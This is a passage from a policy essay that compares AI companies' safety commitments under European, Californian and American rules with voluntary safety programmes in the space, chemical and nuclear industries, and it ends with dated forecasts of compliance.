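The European penalty is by far the largest. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The AI Office can also ask to see what a company hasn't published, which would help to distinguish companies that do nothing from those that act but don't disclose it. But Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement, so the Commission has had only a few months to use these powers.

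New York's law became milder before adoption. According to FPF, the bill that legislators passed set penalties of $10 million and $30 million and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated smaller penalties for the final law.

### The White House's "morally binding" audits

The US government has chosen not to make its own safety rules compulsory. After a meeting with President Trump in September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball describes the agreement in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company undertakes to:

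- adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- give its safety staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into other systems
- have outsiders evaluate its models
- set up an independent committee of its board to review progress reports on the controls

These promises address the lack of auditing that Stelling and colleagues found in most of the published frameworks. Outside evaluators could also check things that raters can't, such as whether a company ran a test it had promised. How much they find will depend on who chooses them, which records they see and whether they can publish an unfavourable result. Duball describes the assessment requirements as broad.

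Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that appoints a lenient evaluator, overrules its safety staff or ignores a critical audit so far faces no stated penalty. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but says it leaves other questions open.

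In early December the companies and a White House task force agreed on deadlines. Safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators are due by 31 December, and internal controls and review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The deadlines will make it easy to count which companies have set up a committee or named an evaluator, but it will be much harder to see whether a committee ever delays a release.

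State law could still make the four promises enforceable. If a company wrote them into its California framework, SB 53 would require the company to keep them.

The ten Dumfries House Principles, also from December, grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. They promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control, but LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Even if they are, compliance with such general wording would be difficult to test.

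### Safety statements as advertising

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may give legal force to promises that companies never meant as contracts. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

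The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It generally treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. Suppose a company advertises that it tests every model for dangerous hacking abilities, and a hospital buys access partly for that reason. If the company skipped the tests, the FTC could treat the statement like any other false claim about a product. It would have a weaker case if the company had said only that it takes safety seriously.

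This approach fits a promise to monitor a product, which matters to the people who use it, better than a promise to pause training. A pause protects mainly people who aren't customers, so the FTC might struggle to show that the promise influenced a purchase. The inquiry hasn't produced a public finding against either company. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how the company designs its models.

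### The legal risk of slowing down together

Antitrust law, by contrast, can make a safety commitment harder to keep. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slower AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

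American law lets a company reduce its output on its own, even if its rivals then do the same. It is much stricter about agreements between competitors to reduce output, since these may leave customers with fewer or worse products at higher prices. OpenAI's slowdown in August was its own decision and carried little antitrust risk. A joint pause could lead to years of litigation, and private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses.

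Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because pausing alone might only benefit less careful rivals. The leading companies could address this by pausing together, but the antitrust suit makes that riskier. Even a weak suit could discourage them from discussing a joint pause, because their lawyers have to advise on the risk before any court has ruled.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing test results, which leaves each company free to compete, from agreeing on when to release a model. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but the guidance might help a company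 defend itself.

### Whether legal exposure leads companies to promise less

Under SB 53, a company can violate the law by breaking any definite promise in its framework, and a vague promise carries much less risk. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company can also remove a demanding rule before the rule applies, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

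Some signs suggest that companies respond to this incentive. Meta declined to sign the European code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI defended itself partly by calling the framework's wording "ambiguous", and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, according to Fortune (2026). A lawyer at Encode, an AI policy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

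Three months later, OpenAI published its separate framework for regulators. It explained that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while the new document covers regulatory obligations. Anthropic had already published a separate compliance framework for California in December 2025 and kept its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary document. Having two documents lets a company make ambitious promises in the one it considers voluntary and fewer in the one a state can enforce. No court has tested whether this works, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements could apply to either document.

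Although it is shorter, OpenAI's regulatory framework adds tiers for loss of control and harmful manipulation that its voluntary Preparedness Framework lacks. Its section headings closely resemble those in a template that METR (2025) based mainly on the European code, so European law probably led OpenAI to promise more than it otherwise would have. California law may now hold the company to those additions.

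In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also called for California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It may have been trying to repair its reputation. The request also makes commercial sense, because a company that has already paid for better monitoring gains if its rivals have to buy it too.

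There is too little evidence so far to show an overall decline in what companies promise. Anthropic removed its pause commitment eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but the company blamed competition and the lack of effective regulation. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes companies setting aside commitments whenever they conflict with a release, which would be a reason to distrust detailed voluntary promises as well. Researchers could test for a decline more directly by counting firm and conditional statements in each version of a framework, before and after January 2026. They would need to include the voluntary policies to avoid counting a promise as dropped when it had only moved to another document.

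The public may be better protected if a company replaces ten intentions with three duties that a court will enforce, provided the three cover the most dangerous cases. Lawmakers can ensure that coverage by setting the minimum themselves, as the FCC did with its five-year disposal limit, but in SB 53 they left the thresholds to the companies.

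## From orbit to AI: which drivers carry over and what they predict

The debris record points to five drivers, or conditions that raise or lower compliance. All five affect AI companies too, though not equally.

| Driver | In orbit | Strength for AI companies | Main evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Few operators clear satellites from high orbits, where disposal takes the most fuel | Strong | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the most expensive one it had made |
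| Private benefit | Geostationary operators protect a ring they expect to go on using | Strong | Leading companies test their models thoroughly, which also improves the product |
| Attribution | Trackers can name the owner of an abandoned rocket stage, but little follows | Strong for documents, weak for internal conduct | Outsiders noticed xAI's late framework but can't count skipped tests |
| Legal duty | Some missions chose lower orbits because of American rules | Moderate and growing | OpenAI's framework for regulators has risk tiers that its voluntary one lacks |
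| Cheap technology | Electric thrusters reduced the fuel needed for disposal | Uncertain | OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors |

Cost explains compliance with expensive promises better than compliance with cheap ones. Six of the 20 Seoul signatories never published a framework, although writing one costs little. The decision rule from the debris comparisons implies that a company may not bother to write a framework if it would gain nothing from having one and lose nothing without it.

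A company's private benefit from preventing theft includes only the losses it would suffer itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. A security measure that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point is then worth $20 million to the developer and $220 million to society. If the measure costs $50 million, the developer won't adopt it. Companies therefore have good reason to guard their model weights, but not enough reason to guard them as well as the public would want.

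The offshore oil industry offers evidence about legal duty that the debris data lack, because many of the same companies work under different rules. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) found that between 2004 and 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in American waters as in European waters. It attributed the gap to differences in safety culture and regulation. Conditions at sea and the mix of work may also differ, but a company's character alone can't explain why its safety record differs between regions.

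In orbit, technology helped compliance most when it let operators comply without giving up revenue. The nearest AI counterpart is a restricted release, like those of Mythos and of Astra's strongest hacking abilities. A company can put a model to use while withholding its most dangerous abilities from the general public, and it loses much less revenue than if it withheld the whole model.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

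Debris could be an unusual case, so voluntary safety programmes in other industries are a useful comparison. The chemical industry launched Responsible Care in Canada in 1985, a year after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted the programme a few years later. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

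Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with over 100 management practices in all. The codes specified which procedures companies should set up but not how far they should cut pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

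King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using the emissions that 3,606 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

E = Σ (e_c / RQ_c)

Here e_c is the number of pounds of chemical c that a plant released in a year, and RQ_c is the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each plant's total with the total they expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

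Members were dirtier than comparable companies at the start, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so the programme may not have slowed members' improvement, but King and Lenox found no sign that it helped. After 1990, other companies cut their emissions faster than before, while members continued at their old pace.

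*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) covers 1988 to 2001 and estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The estimate allows for the possibility that certain kinds of company were more likely to join.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimate that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year per 100 plants, or 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction.

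Self-interest could explain why the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. An accident can wreck a company's own plant and injure its staff, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A company therefore benefits from using what it learns from other members about preventing explosions.

The programme may also have helped the industry without reducing pollution. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. King and Lenox note that companies in an industry share a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public opinion instead of reducing emissions.

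From 2005 the association required its members to get certified by independent auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

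In an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) explain that the auditors certified a company's management system without holding the company to any level of emissions. By 2002 the law already covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add. But the two studies they consider most systematic found that plants certified under ISO 14001, a similar international standard, cut their pollution more than others.

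### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear operators created a much more demanding programme. In December 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island earlier that year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling.

At the time of that study, a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more on preparation and review, then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president revealed every grade to the 26 chief executives in a private room. An executive whose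 site had received a 4 had to explain it immediately.

Poor ratings also cost nuclear operators money, because their joint insurer could see the ratings and charged less to insure sites with good ones. A utility that left INPO risked losing its insurance. Satellite operators have faced no such pressure, because insurers considered collisions too unlikely for debris to affect premiums (Undseth et al., 2021).

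INPO has the backing of a federal regulator that can close a plant. In the mid-1980s, inspectors found employees asleep at work at the Peach Bottom plant, and INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response. The regulator ordered a shutdown, INPO convened an industry panel that condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

INPO describes its current methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). It still reviews plants about every two years, but it now also monitors their data continuously and concentrates on the weaker ones. It keeps the results confidential. If a utility breaks federal rules and doesn't report it, INPO has committed to making sure the regulator finds out.

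Since the 1980s, emergency shutdowns have become much rarer and plants have become more efficient. The commission believes INPO helped, but the regulator, the insurers and decades of experience must have contributed too. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, wrote in slides that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient".

### Why the two programmes had different results

The contrast between Responsible Care and INPO may come partly from how people measured success. Across the chemical industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% between 1987 and 1996, so Responsible Care would also look successful in a before-and-after comparison. Its weakness appears only when researchers compare members with non-members. Nobody can make that comparison for INPO, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it.

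The differences in design are still large. INPO's inspectors watch how people run a plant, whereas chemical companies at first assessed themselves. King and Lenox add that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition, and that its regulator served as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective programmes share pressure from governments or campaign groups, impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules.

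The certification studies suggest that impartial checks aren't enough if the auditors look mainly at procedures. Under the Joint Commitment, an AI company could set up the promised board committee and internal controls, and pass an audit of both, without making its models any safer. An evaluator who tries to make the model misbehave checks behavior directly, more like an INPO inspector watching a control room.

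The debris guidelines fall between INPO and Responsible Care. Outsiders can measure the results, as INPO's inspectors can, but operators usually lose little if they fail to comply, as in Responsible Care. The same drivers fit all three cases reasonably well, so debris doesn't appear to be an exception. The White House and Seoul commitments look more like early Responsible Care, because companies largely assess themselves and nobody can expel them from anything that matters to them. Laws such as SB 53 have begun to provide a regulator, but it does not yet carry out inspections.

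### Differences that could break the comparison

**AI companies write their own rules.** Space agencies had to agree on the debris guidelines, but an AI company can adopt a safety framework without anyone else's consent. An industry that sets its own standards tends to choose easier ones. An oil industry representative told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the safety standards the industry's trade association proposed had come to express the "lowest common denominator".

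A company that owns its rule can also withdraw it. Let C be the cost of keeping a promise, B the private benefit, and q × L the expected penalty for breaking it, as before. Let W be the cost of openly rewriting the promise, mainly in criticism and lost trust. The company keeps its promise only if:

C − B ≤ the smaller of q × L and W

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that delaying a model costs a company $100 million and brings it $20 million in private benefit, for a net cost of $80 million. Breaking its promise to delay carries a 50% chance of a $400 million loss, an expected penalty of $200 million, so the company won't break it. But if rewriting the promise costs only $30 million, the company will rewrite it, and doubling the penalty for a breach wouldn't change that decision. A law could prevent this by applying any weaker rule only to models whose training begins after the change.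 Without such a law, companies' ability to rewrite their promises raises measured compliance while making it less informative.

**There are few companies**, which should raise compliance. King and Lenox cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that in a small group, one or two members may value the shared benefit enough to contribute more than their share. Critics can also follow six or twenty companies individually, which is harder with the owners of thousands of satellites.

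**AI companies compete closely.** Competition lowers compliance with promises to delay or halt, because a company that stops may lose customers to one that doesn't. It has much less effect on promises to publish a document. Nuclear utilities formed INPO when regulation shielded them from most competition, and INPO reports that they still share safety information now that some of them compete. This is mildly encouraging, but it is weak evidence about promises to halt, because utilities can share safety information without ceasing to generate electricity.

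**AI products change within months.** Satellite designers set the fuel load years before the satellite needs it for disposal. An AI company can correct a missing report or a skipped test with its next model, while the managers responsible are still in their jobs. That should improve compliance with promises to test and report. But thresholds also go out of date sooner, which gives companies more reasons, good and bad, to rewrite them.

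**Nobody can observe an AI model the way radar observes a satellite.** This lowers compliance with promises about internal conduct and makes forecasts of that compliance harder to check. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies arms agreements for lessons about AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme that defectors eventually revealed. Inspections don't catch everything either, and an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Governments have more power than companies to keep people quiet, but insiders are likely to matter in AI too, because they can reveal violations that outsiders miss.

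INPO offers a partial solution, because its inspectors have nearly full access but publish almost none of what they see. The same arrangement would suit inspections of model-weight security, where publishing the details could help someone steal the weights. The public would have to trust the inspectors, and a regulator would need to learn of serious failures.

**One serious breach may matter more than the average.** Debris risk is also concentrated, with three rocket families causing most of the danger from newly abandoned stages. In AI, a single release could conceivably do more harm than all the others combined. If companies make n risky decisions and keep their commitments in a share c of them, the chance of at least one breach is:

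P = 1 − c^n

If twelve companies each made four such decisions a year and kept their commitments 98% of the time, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 62%, assuming the decisions were independent. This difference makes a high compliance rate much less reassuring, though it doesn't change how often companies are likely to comply.

### Forecasts for six kinds of commitment

The forecasts below are inferences from the drivers and differences described above, and they don't appear in any of the cited sources. The percentages are judgements and don't come from debris compliance rates. Each forecast runs to the end of 2027.

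| Commitment | Expected direction | Confidence | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework | Up where a law requires it, flat elsewhere | High (85%) | Three of the six Seoul signatories without a framework publish one that no law requires |
| Reporting test results | Up, but with late or incomplete reports | High (90%) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all report on every danger in their frameworks by release day throughout 2027 |
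| Outside testing | Up in number, with few full reports made public | Medium (70%) | Fewer than four of the six Joint Commitment companies name an evaluator, or at least four publish an evaluator's full report |
| Securing model weights | Up, and better than disclosure scores suggest | Low (60%) | Audits or court records show that two leading companies lacked basic protections they had promised |
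| Delaying a release | More delays of weeks, hardly any of many months | Medium (75%) | A leading company goes six months without a stronger model, citing safety, while a rival sells one |
| Halting training | Brief or partial pauses only, and more rewriting | High (90%) | A leading company alone stops training all its most capable models for three months, without a legal order |

Publishing a framework takes little effort and is easy to check, so companies that promised in Seoul to publish one and still haven't probably won't unless a law such as California's applies to them.

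Test reports are almost as visible, but preparing them can delay a launch. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's reports suggest that the gaps will be late or incomplete reports. SB 53 should make it rare for a company to publish no report at all, but it leaves room for argument about what a report must contain.

Naming an outside evaluator, as the Joint Commitment companies have agreed to do, is easy, but publishing an unfavourable report could seriously harm a company. Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to unreleased models, which weakens their position in any disagreement about publication.

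AI companies have a strong private motive to protect their model weights, but outsiders can see almost nothing of how they do it, so the low disclosure scores probably understate how secure the weights are. This forecast deserves little confidence because it could be wrong for years without anyone outside the companies finding out, so a lack of bad news would be weak evidence for it.

A company can often accept a brief delay, particularly when it is short of computing power or can offer a restricted version in the meantime. All three decisions to hold back a model in 2026 fit that description, and none kept users waiting for more than about two months. These cases don't show what a company would do if the safety problem took a year to solve.

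Halting training costs a company the most and directly benefits its rivals, and companies can rewrite a promise to halt before it applies. OpenAI's slowdown in August was partial and followed a serious break-in. A joint pause would remove much of the competitive disadvantage, so the forecast would no longer hold if governments gave companies legal protection to agree on one.

### Whether one analogy can support any conclusion

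The debris record may seem to predict nothing about AI companies, because it can be cited for both optimism and pessimism. Compliance has been good among geostationary operators but poor for heavy satellites in low orbit.

That is a good reason not to transfer the percentages, but it weakens a claim about causes less, because the same driver has to fit several contrasts at once. Private benefit would be a poor explanation if geostationary operators had the worse record, or if Responsible Care had cut pollution but not accidents.

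The choice of cases could still mislead, because nobody has drawn a random sample of voluntary safety programmes. INPO is well known because it seems to have worked, and researchers could study Responsible Care so closely because American law made companies report their emissions. The Deepwater Horizon commission, which was investigating a disaster and looking for warnings, describes two voluntary schemes that ended badly. One let investment banks assess their own risks before the 2008 crisis, and the other covered coal ash storage.

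Such explanations are also easy to adjust once the results are known. Vidovic and colleagues expected independent certification to reduce emissions, but it had no measurable effect. The auditors may well have examined the wrong things, but that explanation is more convincing to someone who already believes in audits. The forecasts have dates to make such adjustments harder. If a leading company halts its training for three months in 2027 without others doing the same, cost matters less to AI companies than the debris record suggests.
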